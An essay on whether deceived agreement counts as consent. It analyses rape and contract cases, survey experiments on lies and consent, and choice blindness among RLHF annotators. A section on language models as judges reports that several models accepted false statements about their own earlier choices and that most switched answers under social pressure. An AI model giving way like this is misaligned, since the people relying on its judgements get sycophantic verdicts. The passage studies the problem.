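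The High Court's *Julian Assange -v- Swedish Prosecution Authority* (2011) was an extradition case, so the judges had to decide whether the conduct alleged against WikiLeaks' founder would be a crime in England, not whether it had happened. One allegation was that he had sex without a condom with a woman who had agreed only to sex with one. He said the sex was consensual, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Assange extradition may proceed, Britain's High Court rules* (2011). Swedish prosecutors later dropped their investigation without charging him. The High Court held that section 76 did not apply, because there was no deception about the nature or purpose of the act. But if the woman had made her condition clear, a jury could find that she did not consent under the general definition of consent.

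In 2013, the same court reached a similar conclusion about a man who had promised to withdraw before ejaculating but allegedly never intended to. The court reasoned that the woman had lost her choice about the "crucial feature" on which she had based her consent. Read literally, this reasoning would cover any feature that was crucial to her, including the man's religion.

The Court of Appeal ruled out that possibility in *R v Lawrance* (2020). Jason Lawrance met a woman through a dating website and told her that he had had a vasectomy. She asked him again before they had sex, explained that she did not want to risk pregnancy, and agreed to unprotected intercourse when he reassured her. The next morning he admitted by message that he was still fertile. She became pregnant and had an abortion. The trial judge dismissed the distinction between the act and its consequences as "artificial", and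 a jury convicted Lawrance of rape.

The Court of Appeal restored the distinction and quashed the two convictions that rested on this lie. It held that a lie can undo consent only if it is closely connected to the performance of the sexual act, not merely to the circumstances around it. The woman in *Assange* had set a physical limit on what the man could do, whereas Lawrance's victim had accepted unprotected intercourse and was deceived only about the risks. The fact that she would have refused had she known the truth was not enough, because the same could be true of lies about marriage, politics, religion, jobs or wealth. The court added that it made no difference whether a defendant lied outright or kept silent. A duty-first account would normally treat a direct lie as worse than silence, so English law has moved some way from focusing on how the defendant behaved.

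Krebs (2020), in *Rape, consent and a lie about fertility*, objects that the result depends on whether a method of contraception keeps out ejaculate or only sperm. Murray (2023), in *Sexual Offences and Defined Consent*, sees this as a sign that judges have been drawn into the hair-splitting they hoped to avoid. The Court of Appeal had also held in 2013 that deceiving a partner about one's gender changes the nature of a sexual act. Judges regard it as obvious that deception about marital status does not, and Murray thinks this reflects the judges' own ideas about sex rather than those of the people involved.

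Lawrance's lie could well have led to a conviction in Canada. He was dishonest and exposed the woman to a pregnancy she had chosen to avoid, and the same two facts established fraud in Hutchinson. The table compares the descriptions the judges could have used in each case.

| Case | A description of what she agreed to that also fits what happened | A description that fits only what she agreed to | Decision |
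|---|---|---|---|
| Sham marriage | Intercourse with this man | Intercourse with her husband | She consented |
| Pierced condom | Intercourse with this man | Intercourse with an intact condom | She agreed, but fraud undid her consent |
| No condom, Canada | Intercourse with this man | Intercourse with a condom | On her evidence, she did not agree |
| No condom, England | Intercourse with this man | Intercourse with a condom | A jury could find that she did not consent |
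| False vasectomy | Unprotected intercourse with this man | Intercourse with an infertile man | She consented |

In every row, the description in the third column is closer to what mattered to the woman. If the perceived-world reading includes her reasons for agreeing, it would favour that description each time. The judges used that description only when they could point to a physical difference.

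### Rubenfeld's riddle

The legal scholar Jed Rubenfeld thinks this treatment of sexual consent is arbitrary. *No Way Around Consent* (Dougherty 2013) sets out the puzzle. In theft, trespass and contract, a lie about one's job or personal characteristics can undo consent even though it is only fraud in the inducement. If rape is sex without valid consent, and it is wrong because it violates sexual autonomy, then a man who gets a woman to have sex with him by falsely claiming he went to Yale should count as a rapist. Few people accept this, but Rubenfeld sees no principled way to avoid convicting him while still convicting a man who impersonates a woman's husband.

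Rubenfeld responds by rejecting sexual autonomy as the basis of rape law. He argues that rape, like slavery and torture, violates a right to *self-possession*, meaning physical control over one's own body. In his view, someone who agrees to sex because of a lie keeps that control, so the liar has not raped them.

Dougherty replies that Rubenfeld's account still depends on consent. Some people willingly let a partner tie them up, so Rubenfeld must ask whether a person consented to losing control. But by Rubenfeld's own argument, the lie about Yale would undo that consent too. The encounter would then be innocent until the woman asked the liar to tie her up, when it would become rape.

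Rubenfeld's principle also excuses men whom most people would want to punish. Daniel Boro, posing as a doctor, persuaded women that they had a fatal blood disease that could be cured by sex with a man injected with a serum. Boro then presented himself as that man. Raymond Mitchell telephoned women, pretended to be their partners and asked them to wait for him in bed, blindfolded. In both cases, the women kept physical control of their bodies throughout.

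Dougherty therefore accepts the conclusion Rubenfeld wanted to avoid, that there is a strong case for treating sex obtained by any lie that affects the other person's consent as a serious sexual crime, though perhaps a lesser one than rape. Misleading make-up would remain legal if it made no difference to the partner's decision. Staying silent would often be legal too, because people have an interest in privacy. Dougherty shares the intuition that lying about Yale "isn't that bad" and is unsure whether legislators could draft a workable law. The argument shows that the traditional list of exceptions needs a justification, but it doesn't rule one out. A legislature might reasonably decide that some wrongs are too hard to prove, or too common, to justify prison.

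Murray proposes a reform called *defined consent*. Anyone who consents to sex has some idea of the encounter they are agreeing to, whether it is explicit ("sex with a condom") or just a picture in their mind, and they consent only to that encounter. The reform would write the perceived-world reading into criminal law. Lawrance would be guilty, and so would Papadimitropoulos if the jury believed Karnezi. People who had no way of knowing about a partner's mistake would have some protection, because rape in England also requires that the defendant did not reasonably believe the other person consented. But juries would have to decide which parts of the picture defined the encounter, and the case of Alice and her Robert Redford impersonator suggests that this would often be difficult.

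Other reformers would create separate offences. *R v Linekar*, a 1995 English case, concerned a man who promised a prostitute £25 for sex and then left without paying. The court held that she had consented. Chadha argues that neither she nor the woman in *Assange*, if the allegation was true, gave morally valid consent. But consent may have been missing for different reasons in the two cases, and Chadha suggests that if so, they should be different crimes.

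Experts are far from agreeing on a replacement. The Criminal Law Reform Now Network's *Reforming the Relationship between Sexual Consent, Deception and Mistake* (2023), a consultation on English law, begins with ten rival proposals by different authors. New South Wales has tried a list of exceptions. Since 2022, a person there who takes part in sexual activity because of a "fraudulent inducement" does not consent, but lies about income, wealth or feelings don't count as fraudulent inducements. These exceptions cover some of the most common lies in courtship, but apparently not the lie about Yale.

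### The objective test of agreement

In contract law, judges usually hold people to what they appeared to agree to, even if they had something else in mind. Lawyers call this the *objective test*. The classic English case is *Smith v Hughes* (1871). A farmer showed a racehorse trainer a sample of oats, and the trainer agreed to buy a larger quantity. The trainer thought they were last season's oats, which he needed for his horses. When he found they were new, he refused to take them. Mr Justice Blackburn said that if a man "so conducts himself that a reasonable man would believe" he is agreeing to the other party's terms, and the other party relies on this, he is bound as if he had meant to agree.

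Under this test, the trainer's private belief that the oats were old didn't matter. ICLR, which publishes law reports, summarises the case as holding that a buyer can't escape a contract merely because the seller went along with the buyer's self-deception. The result would have been different if the trainer had thought the farmer was *promising* him old oats, and the farmer had known this. The court ordered a new trial because the jury might have confused a mistake about the oats' age with a mistake about what the farmer was promising. A later ruling quoted in vLex's *Smith v Hughes* states this limit more generally, saying that someone who knows which terms the other party means to offer cannot hold him to different ones.

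The actual-world reading is strongest in contract law. The trainer agreed to buy oats like the sample, and new oats fitted that description whatever he believed about them. But even here the reading needs a qualification, because a person is bound by the bargain as a reasonable observer would understand it, so the farmer could not have delivered barley. In another case, reported by the Estates Gazette, a landowner meant to grant limited grazing rights, while the other party was thinking of farming the land all year. A county court judge found that they had not agreed on anything. The Court of Appeal disagreed and held that the contract was for grazing, because the man had appeared to ask only for that and the owner had understood him that way.

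This resembles Dougherty's view that the scope of consent depends on the available evidence of what someone means to allow. Traders have a strong reason to accept such a rule. If a buyer's secret belief could cancel a sale, no seller could safely spend the money. A person deciding whom to have sex with has much more at stake in being right than a buyer does, and the other person has much less to lose by asking than a seller does.

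The objective test fails when a reasonable observer could not choose between the two parties' interpretations. In *Raffles v Wichelhaus* (1864), a buyer agreed to purchase cotton arriving from Bombay on a ship called the *Peerless*. Two ships of that name made the voyage, one sailing in October and the other in December. The buyer said he had meant the October ship, and the seller offered cotton from the December one. The court ruled for the buyer but gave no reasons. Most lawyers take the case to mean that there was no contract, although each party had approved a sale. They disagree about whether the reason was that the parties had different ships in mind or that nothing they had said indicated which ship.

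### Knowing that one does not know

Lawyers call it *conscious ignorance* when a person knows that she is missing information and goes ahead anyway. In the Wisconsin case of *Wood v. Boynton* (1885), a woman sold a small stone to a jeweller for one dollar when neither of them knew what it was. It turned out to be an uncut diamond worth about $700, and the court refused to undo the sale.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), an influential summary of American law, gives the general principle. A party bears the risk of a mistake if she is aware that she has only limited knowledge of the relevant facts but "treats [her] limited knowledge as sufficient". This is a form of the process reading. Although the seller never approved selling a diamond for a dollar, she approved selling an unidentified stone without having it examined and accepted that it might be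 valuable.

The principle also explains why O'Neill's patient, who chose not to ask for more detail, has a weaker complaint than one who never suspected there was anything to ask. The principle doesn't help a deceiver. If the jeweller had recognised the diamond and sworn that it was glass, the woman would no longer have been relying on her own judgement that she knew enough.

### Void and voidable contracts

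A *void* contract has no legal effect from the start, whereas a *voidable* one takes effect but gives one party the right to set it aside, or *rescind* it. In contract law, fraud in the factum, such as telling someone that the deed she is signing is a different kind of document, can make an agreement void. Fraud in the inducement normally makes it voidable.

The difference matters most when a swindler has resold something to an innocent buyer. In *Lewis v Averay* (1971), Lewis advertised his car, and a buyer claimed to be the actor Richard Greene and produced a pass to a film studio. Lewis let him take the car in return for a cheque. By the time the cheque proved worthless, the man had sold the car to Averay, who knew nothing of the fraud. The English Court of Appeal held that Lewis had made a contract with the man in front of him, despite mistaking his identity. The contract was voidable,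 but Lewis had not set it aside before the second sale, so Averay kept the car.

In *Shogun Finance v Hudson* (2003), a swindler visited a car dealer with a stolen driving licence belonging to a Mr Patel. The dealer sent Patel's details to a finance company, which checked his credit and approved a hire-purchase agreement in his name. The swindler took the car and sold it to Hudson, who bought it in good faith. The House of Lords decided by three votes to two that the company had dealt only with the person named in the written agreement. Since Patel had agreed to nothing, there was no contract, and Hudson had no right to the car.

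Lewis and Alice each dealt face to face with an impostor, but Lewis made a contract, while Alice did not validly consent to sex. This is partly because Lewis, a student, mainly wanted to sell his car, and the buyer's identity mattered to him as a sign that the cheque was good. But the court was also choosing which of two innocent people should bear a loss. The dissenting judges in *Shogun* thought that this choice should decide cases whether the parties dealt in person or on paper, because a company that hands over a car to a stranger takes a risk either way, and an innocent buyer shouldn't bear the loss. Their view seems preferable, since neither Averay nor Hudson could have known how the swindler had obtained the car.

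Voidability lets the deceived person decide what to do once she knows the truth. Suppose a dealer winds back a car's odometer and sells the car to a woman who thinks it is nearly new. She owns the car, but when she discovers the fraud, she can return it and recover her money, or keep it because she has grown to like it. The actual-world reading explains why she bought this car and not an imaginary one with fewer miles on it. The perceived-world reading explains her complaint. The process reading explains why she can get out of the bargain when the trainer in *Smith v Hughes* could not, since the dealer lied to her and the farmer had not lied to the trainer. But all three readings concern only what her original approval covered, so none of them accounts for her later choice to keep or return the car.

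This also avoids the difficulty that Bromwich and Millum found in consent that becomes valid after the event. If the buyer keeps the car, she makes a new decision, with better information, about whether the sale should stand. She doesn't change what she agreed to on the day of the sale. She can lose the right to rescind if she waits too long or if an innocent person buys the car before she rescinds, so the dealer's later customers don't remain in doubt indefinitely.

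Rubenfeld's comparison with contract is therefore less damaging than it first appears. In contract law too, a lie about one's background does not usually make the agreement void, but lets the deceived party choose whether to cancel it. Criminal law can't offer that choice in the same form, because a sexual encounter can't be undone and a court has to decide whether the act was a crime when it took place. A lesser offence of the kind Dougherty and Chadha suggest would at least give judges an outcome between a rape conviction and acquittal.

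## Experiments on deceived agreement and swapped choices

Judges usually treat consent to sex as valid despite a lie, unless the lie was about the act itself or the other person's identity. Most people appear to agree, and they take much the same view of lies about surgery, research and police searches, where the law is often stricter about deception.

In *Commonsense Consent* (2020), Sommers asked American adults online about more than two dozen short stories. In each story, one person knows another's deal-breaker and tells an outright lie to win their agreement. Most theorists of consent, whether they start from awareness or from duties, would say these lies invalidate the consent.

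### Consent despite a lie

In one story, Ellen tells Frank that she refuses to sleep with married men. Frank is married but says he isn't, and she agrees to sleep with him. Sommers asked 100 people whether Ellen had consented, on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much"). The average answer was 77. About a third of participants gave the full 100, and only 12 per cent chose a number below 50. They still judged Frank harshly, rating the wrongness of his behaviour at 85 out of 100 and his likeability at 13. The table shows the results for this story and some of the others.

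| What the lie was about | Participants | Average consent rating |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a sexual partner is married | 100 | 77 |
| Which college a sexual partner attended | 57 | 73 |
| Whether a sexual partner has a criminal record | 54 | 62 |
| Whether a sexual partner has HIV, which he then transmits | 52 | 49 |
| Whether insurance will pay for ankle surgery | 97 | 67 |
| What the police are searching a flat for | 58 | 82 |
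| The purpose of a research study | 51 | 73 |
| Whether a house has termites | 48 | 73 |

Participants were sharply divided over the HIV story, with about half on each side, which the average does not show. Sixty per cent said the encounter was not rape, though some thought it was a different crime, such as assault or attempted murder.

Sommers then gave five of the stories, one each about sex, surgery, a police search, research and a contract, to 252 people chosen to match the make-up of the US population. Most saw consent in all five, and the ratings did not differ significantly between stories. This complicates Rubenfeld's riddle, which rests on the premise that lies undo consent almost everywhere except in sex. It also counts against the idea that people excuse Frank's lie only because they take sexual deception lightly. The contract story, about a house sale, is weaker evidence than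 the others because this kind of fraud only makes a contract voidable, so participants who said that the buyers consented may still have thought they could get their money back.

### What respondents meant by consent

Someone who says that Ellen consented could mean that she gave Frank permission, that he did not wrong her, or only that she said yes willingly. Participants gave high ratings for wrongness, so they are unlikely to have meant that Frank did not wrong her. To find out whether they meant more than that she said yes willingly, Sommers compared agreement obtained by a lie with no agreement at all.

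In one comparison, a patient named Sophia is about to have ankle surgery, and her surgeon offers to fix a bunion on her other foot at the same time. She wants this only if her insurance will pay. In one version, the surgeon tells her it won't, and she refuses. In the other, he lies and she agrees. In both versions, he fixes the bunion while she is under anaesthetic. If the lie made her agreement worthless, the two operations should seem equally bad.

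The 101 participants gave an average consent rating of 8 when Sophia had refused and 42 when the surgeon had lied. Their support for punishing him for operating against her wishes was 6.2 on a seven-point scale when she had refused and 5.0 when he had lied. A similar story about sex produced a larger difference. In it, Emily will have sex with her boyfriend only if he has had a test for the Zika virus, and he goes ahead without one. Participants' average agreement that he raped her was 4.5 out of 7 when she had refused and 2.2 when he had lied about the test.

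Sommers concludes that people treat deceived agreement as real consent, which makes the other person's conduct less wrong. The bunion results support a weaker claim. The average of 42 is below the midpoint of the scale, and 60 per cent of participants said that as jurors they would find that the lying surgeon had committed battery. The figure was 69 per cent when Sophia had refused, a difference that could be due to chance. If participants had thought that Sophia gave full permission, few of them should have voted for battery.

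Sommers also compared lies with threats. In the scenario, Kevin gets Ann to sleep with him either by lying about being married or by threatening to reveal an embarrassing secret. People in an earlier test had rated the lie and the threat as about equally wrong. Among 111 participants, the average consent rating was 76 for the lie and 31 for the threat, so they did not treat every "yes" as consent. Another group of 151 saw much less consent when Kevin bought Ann drinks until she could hardly stand than when he lied to her.

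Participants in the first of these groups answered the same question in other words, and the wording made a difference.

| Did Ann... | After the lie | After the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Consent to sex with Kevin? | 76 | 31 |
| Willingly have sex with him? | 84 | 28 |
| Freely choose to have sex with him? | 83 | 30 |
| Give him permission? | 82 | 57 |

When Kevin threatened Ann, the ratings for consent were close to those for willingness and far below those for permission. Some participants seem to have used "permission" to mean only that she said yes, and "consent" to mean that she said yes willingly. The best interpretation of all these results is that most people think Ann agreed willingly when she was deceived, and that willing agreement removes part of the wrong Kevin did. The results don't show that people think she completely released him from his duty to her, which philosophers call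 permissive consent.

There is better evidence that ordinary people connect consent with rights. In *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*, Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2022) asked whether consent requires a good decision or only the capacity to make one. In their first study, 364 people read about an agreement to surgery, sex or a police search. In the surgery version, a doctor honestly describes an operation to a patient, Marvin, who either thinks it through, could think it through but doesn't bother, or is unable to. Participants then said whether the doctor had Marvin's permission and whether his "yes" counted as consent.

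Participants were less likely to accept Marvin's consent when he lacked the ability to decide, but not when he had that ability and failed to use it. In a later study, people's judgements about whether consent was valid also affected what they thought third parties had a right or a duty to do, even when the act was immoral. That fits the idea that one person's permission can take away a bystander's right to interfere. But nobody lies to Marvin, so the surgery story isn't evidence that people think a deceived patient gives the same kind of permission.

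The emphasis on ability helps explain why participants distinguished a deceived Ann from a drunk one, since a lie leaves her able to think. It doesn't explain why they distinguished her from a threatened Ann, who can also think but whose options are bad. Many participants mentioned this difference themselves, writing that Kevin's lie did not force Ann to do anything and that she could have said no.

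### Why most lies seem compatible with consent

One possible explanation is that participants blamed the deceived person for being careless. One participant wrote of a woman in the stories that "she had to be careful and sniff things out". But participants could equally have blamed Ann for telling Kevin her secret or accepting his drinks, and most still said she did not consent in those stories.

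Another possibility is that people judge by what the person wanted at the time. A deceived person may be eager to go ahead, unlike a threatened one. Sommers tested this with 152 people and three stories about a woman named Alexandra. In one, the identical twin of the man she is dating gets into her bed and pretends to be him. In the other two, the man she is dating lies to her, in one about having HIV and in the other about being married.

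Alexandra wants to have sex in all three stories, but the average consent rating was 26 for the twin, compared with 46 for the lie about HIV and 79 for the lie about marriage. Ratings for rape, in the same order, were 73, 34 and 5. Whether Alexandra wanted sex with her partner again depends on how we describe him. If we say she never wanted sex with the twin, we have to explain why she did want sex with a married man, since she had ruled that out too.

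Sommers's preferred explanation is that a lie undoes consent when it concerns the essence of the act. This is hard to test with the twin case, because a partner's identity is both essential to sex and extremely important to most people. Sommers wrote stories that separate essence from importance and gave them to 604 people. In one, Brett lets a professor examine him in front of medical students because he wants to do something useful. In one version, the professor lies about whether the students will learn anything new. In the other, he says he will examine Brett's abdomen but examines his ears.

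Participants thought that Brett cared more about being useful than about which part of his body the professor examined. Yet they thought he consented less when the professor examined the wrong part. Stories about a tattoo and a shop purchase gave the same pattern. These results count against Manson's theory as an account of ordinary opinion, since it predicts that lies about stronger deal-breakers reduce consent more. The public's view is closer to the old legal distinction between fraud in the factum and fraud in the inducement.

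It also inherits the problem with that distinction. If we decide what is essential to an act by asking which lies undo consent, the explanation is circular. Sommers (2023), in *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation*, looked for an independent measure in how people describe actions. One test uses the word "by". It makes sense to say that a man woke his neighbours by ringing a bell, but not that he rang the bell by waking his neighbours, so people treat the description after "by" as more basic. This test predicted people's judgements about consent, while a test of what someone was "basically doing" did not.

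So people may have a fairly regular way of choosing the description that courts have struggled to choose, but that regularity doesn't justify their choice. If a feature that matters a great deal to Brett isn't part of how other people describe the examination, he can't protect himself from lies about it. Sommers calls this ordinary concept of consent "hegemonic, not pluralistic", because it imposes one standard on everyone whatever they value, which Dougherty wanted to avoid.

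Most respondents apply the perceived-world reading only to a few central features, such as who is in the bed or which part of the body a doctor examines. For everything else, they treat the agreement as covering what actually happened. The process reading has little influence on their judgements of consent, since most still see consent in these stories even though the procedure is dishonest. The High Court of Australia took a similar approach to Karnezi's sham marriage. However, everyone in these surveys knew the truth and was judging a fictional stranger, and a person who had just discovered such a lie might answer very differently.

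### Defending a choice one did not make

People can also be wrong about their own approvals. In *choice blindness*, a person fails to notice that someone has replaced the option they chose with one they rejected. Petter Johansson and colleagues demonstrated this in 2005 by asking people to choose between photographs of faces, secretly swapping some of the chosen photographs, and asking people to explain their choices. According to Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), participants noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time. Many gave detailed, confident reasons for preferring the face they had rejected.

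Later experiments by the same group reversed people's stated opinions on moral issues. Participants noticed between a third and a half of these changes, but some argued for the opposite of what they had said. The swaps can also have lasting effects. People became more likely to choose faces they wrongly believed they had chosen before, and reversing people's political answers changed how they intended to vote.

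Wu tried the method on the kind of work that produces data for RLHF. Fifty people recruited online each picked the better AI answer in 20 pairs. After each of ten of these choices, the next page showed one answer as the person's selection and asked them to justify it. On four of those pages, the answer shown was the one they had rejected. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9 per cent), and 39 of the 50 never objected.

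One participant was given two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose the one that linked the name to the planet Venus. The answer swapped in for it wrongly said that Lucifer *is* a planet, and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the sun and moon. The participant then praised this answer for being specific and accurate.

Most of the other justifications were less striking. Wu used language models to sort them, without telling the models which swaps participants had noticed, and then checked the results.

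| What the justification showed | Number of swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The participant objected to the swap | 18 | 9% |
| The reasons fitted the original choice | 69 | 34.5% |
| The reasons fitted the swapped answer | 42 | 21% |
| The reasons were too vague to fit either | 71 | 35.5% |

Participants clearly defended the wrong answer in about a fifth of cases. In a third of cases, they gave reasons for the answer they had really chosen, perhaps because they remembered it and barely looked at the new page. Nine people who never objected described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards. Their silence during the task was not agreement, whether they noticed the swaps at the time and decided not to object or worked them out only when the questionnaire prompted them.

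The experiment shows that asking annotators to explain or confirm a recorded choice is a poor way to find errors in the record. The 91 per cent figure is not an error rate for RLHF labels, since the swap came after the participant had chosen. Ordinary annotation systems don't secretly swap people's answers, and many keep both answers on the screen.

### Language models as judges

Developers can use language models instead of people to compare answers, so Wu tested fifteen models. Each model chose between two answers and gave reasons. The experimenter then calmly referred to the other answer as the model's choice and asked why it was better. Nine models went along with this at most 1.5 per cent of the time, and the other six did so between 4 and 33 per cent of the time.

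The models' first replies were still in the conversation, so they may have needed only to compare two pieces of text to detect the error. When Wu had the models state only their choice, without reasons, four of them accepted the false statement significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 52 per cent. Six models still caught nearly every error.

Social pressure had a much larger effect. The experimenter correctly stated the model's choice but said that the other answer was much better and asked it to reconsider. Among the thirteen models that received this test in its proper form, the median model switched 91 per cent of the time. This differs from choice blindness because the experimenter did not misstate the original choice, but it creates the same difficulty for anyone using a second answer to check the first. The models Wu tested are no longer the leading ones,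 and newer models may do better or worse.

### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu also measured how much damage wrong labels would do. Wu took about 160,000 comparisons published by the AI company Anthropic, reversed between 0 and 50 per cent of the labels at random, and trained two kinds of reward model on the results. The usual test of a reward model is *pairwise accuracy*, or how often it gives the higher score to the answer people preferred. For the smaller model, reversing 10 per cent of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30 per cent lowered it by 4.5.

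The average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster. For the smaller model, it halved when about 16 per cent of the labels were wrong, and for the larger one, when about 33 per cent were. The formula that Christiano and colleagues used for reward models shows why the two measures differ. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 80 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about 1.39 points. If 20 per cent of the labels are reversed, A wins 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent of the recorded comparisons, and its lead falls to about 0.75. A is still ahead, so a test that checks only the order does not detect the change. If half the labels are reversed, A and B each win half the time, and the labels contain no information about which is better.

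Wu then used the damaged reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and measured quality with a reward model trained on the original labels. With half the labels reversed, the highest-scoring answers were no better than ones picked at random, as expected, since the labels then carried no information. But the damaged model's own scores kept rising as the number of answers grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen what looked like steady improvement.

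Real mistakes are unlikely to be spread evenly. When Wu reversed the 30 per cent of labels where the two answers had the closest scores, the damage was nearly as bad as reversing half of all labels at random. Reversing the 30 per cent with the widest gaps did much less harm. If annotators are least certain about close comparisons, they will tend to make errors where errors do the most damage. But Wu's evidence that close cases are also most open to swapping comes from the language models, not the fifty annotators.

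### Ratings without a preference

An annotator's choice may be recorded correctly and still express no preference. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) borrow the idea of a *non-attitude* from research on public opinion. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people answered the same political questions so differently at different times that they seemed to have no stable opinion and to have answered only because they were asked.

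Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes from *constructed preferences*, which people form on the spot from whatever seems relevant. A constructed preference partly reflects what a person cares about, but it may change with the wording of the question. They also distinguish both from measurement errors, as when an annotator misunderstands the task, and from genuine preferences, which should stay fairly stable.

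PRISM is a collection of people's ratings of AI replies. Among 683 pairs of very similar items from PRISM that the same person had rated, 136 had scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. In 44 cases, the person had rated exactly the same exchange twice. One annotator gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

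Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. All 44 had already been selected for inconsistency, so these proportions don't mean that most ratings reflect no real preference. The classification is also partly a matter of judgement, because it relied on whether the content gave people anything to have a preference about. An annotator who scores a greeting at random might still have firm views about medical advice.

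People were also inconsistent in a second collection, PluriHarms, where they rated how harmful requests to an AI system would be. When two requests meant the same thing but used different words, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in about 17 per cent of cases. One annotator rated a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

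Such errors do not necessarily cancel out. The more consistent half of annotators rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half did, and removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the results towards leniency. But the scale could partly explain it, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether removing highly inconsistent annotators would produce better reward models.

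These findings suggest another way that someone could approve an outcome without endorsing anything. An annotator who scores a greeting at random may understand it perfectly, but the score doesn't reflect any attitude toward it, so asking what the annotator believed won't help to interpret the score.

### Whether later endorsement confirms an approval

Choice blindness shows that asking people whether a result is what they wanted may do little to settle doubts about their approval. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a recorded choice is wrong, and asks the annotator to explain it. If annotators never object to a correct record and fail to object to 91 per cent of wrong ones, as in Wu's experiment, then hearing no objection should raise the auditor's confidence in the record only to about 52 per cent. With the detection rates for moral opinions, it would rise to between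 60 and 67 per cent. An objection would be far more informative, because under these assumptions it would show that the record was wrong.

Even a sincere endorsement may have formed after the choice. If people come to like a face because a false report led them to believe they chose it, their later praise is evidence of what they like now. Treating it as evidence of why they made the original choice would repeat the mistake of letting Riya's change of heart validate her earlier consent. The buyer who keeps her car after discovering the odometer fraud is in a stronger position, because nobody has to treat her new decision as a report of the old one.

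A better check would be to present both options again without saying which one the person chose. Changing the order and wording, as Ghafouri and colleagues recommend, would also help reveal answers that depend on the presentation. Someone who chooses the same option each time probably has a stable preference between the options as they perceive them.

That still doesn't show that they see the options correctly. Wu's participants could read both answers, and the swap misled them about which one they had chosen. The evaluators who watched the robot hand knew which clip they had chosen but were wrong about what it showed. We therefore can't use choice-blindness experiments to determine whether those evaluators approved a grasp or a hand in front of a ball. If they saw the same clips from the same camera every day for a week, they might choose the same one every time and consistently explain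 that the hand was holding the ball.

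## Decision theory on separating beliefs from values

A person can consistently choose an option and sincerely defend it while being wrong about what it is. To learn what that person values, an observer also has to work out what they believed. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, helps show how much an observer can learn about both from choices alone.

The standard model treats an approval as a judgement about *expected value*. A person multiplies the probability she assigns to each possible outcome by its value to her, and adds the results. She approves an option if its total is higher than the alternative's. Suppose Anna and Beth each agree to the same operation, and each assigns a value of 5 to life without it.

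| | Chance of success, in her view | Value of success | Value of failure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.9 | 10 | −10 | 9 − 1 = 8 |
| Beth | 0.5 | 16 | 0 | 8 + 0 = 8 |

Both women sign identical forms, but if the real chance of success is 0.5, the operation is worth 0 to Anna, who would refuse it if she knew, while it is still worth 8 to Beth. On the perceived-world reading, Anna approved an operation that nearly always works, and Beth approved one that works half the time.

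### What further choices reveal

Knowing what each woman believed would help. If the surgeon told Anna that nine operations in ten succeed, and she trusted him, an observer can infer her probabilities. Her approval still doesn't determine her values, because a success worth 9 and a failure worth −1 would give her the same total, 8, as a success worth 10 and a failure worth −10. The observer could distinguish these by asking whether she would still agree if the chance of success were 70 per cent. With values of 10 and −10 she would refuse, because she would want at least a 75 per cent chance, but with 9 and −1 she would agree, because she would accept anything above 60 per cent.

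If nobody knows what the women believed, bets may reveal it. We could offer each woman a choice between £100 if the operation succeeds and £100 if she draws a red ball from a bag of 100 balls. Anna should prefer the bet on the operation unless the bag holds more than 90 red balls, while Beth should switch at 50. The philosopher Frank Ramsey used bets this way in early work on decision theory. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage set out axioms of consistent choice. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, explains that if a person's preferences over a rich enough set of options obey these axioms, only one set of probabilities is consistent with those preferences. The preferences also fix her values, apart from the choice of a zero point and a unit.

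The result assumes that an outcome is worth the same to a person whatever else turns out to be true. That is doubtful for Anna, since £100 may be worth much less to her if the operation has failed. Duffie (2014), in *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading*, points out that without this assumption, a difference in beliefs can look like a difference in values. Anna's choices also fit a woman who thinks success and failure equally likely, but cares 1.8 times as much about anything that happens after a success and 0.2 times as much about anything that happens after a failure. The operation is then worth 0.5 × 18 + 0.5 × (−2) = 8, and she switches bets at 90 red balls, as Anna does. To tell the two women apart, an observer needs evidence other than their choices, such as what the surgeon told them or what they say they expect.

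### The walker and the noodle shop

People often guess at someone's beliefs and wishes together. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote a program that does this for an imaginary person walking through a small grid of streets to find lunch. The streets contain a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. In one episode, the walker takes a longer route than necessary to the café. The noodle shop is closed, but the observer doesn't know whether the walker knew that.

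The program starts with many possible walkers, who differ in how much they like each place, what they believe about which shops are open, how easily temptation sways them and how often they choose at random. It calculates how likely each walker was to take the observed route. It then uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, to combine these results with how plausible each kind of walker was to begin with.

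The program allows for several explanations. If the walker firmly believed that the noodle shop was open, the best explanation of his route is that he badly wanted noodles. If he didn't believe it was open, the route is no evidence about whether he likes noodles. He may also have gone the long way round to avoid passing a doughnut shop that he knew he couldn't resist. On the first explanation, his route shows that he approved of a noodle lunch and only settled for the café. An observer who assumed that the walker knew everything about the shops would never consider that explanation.

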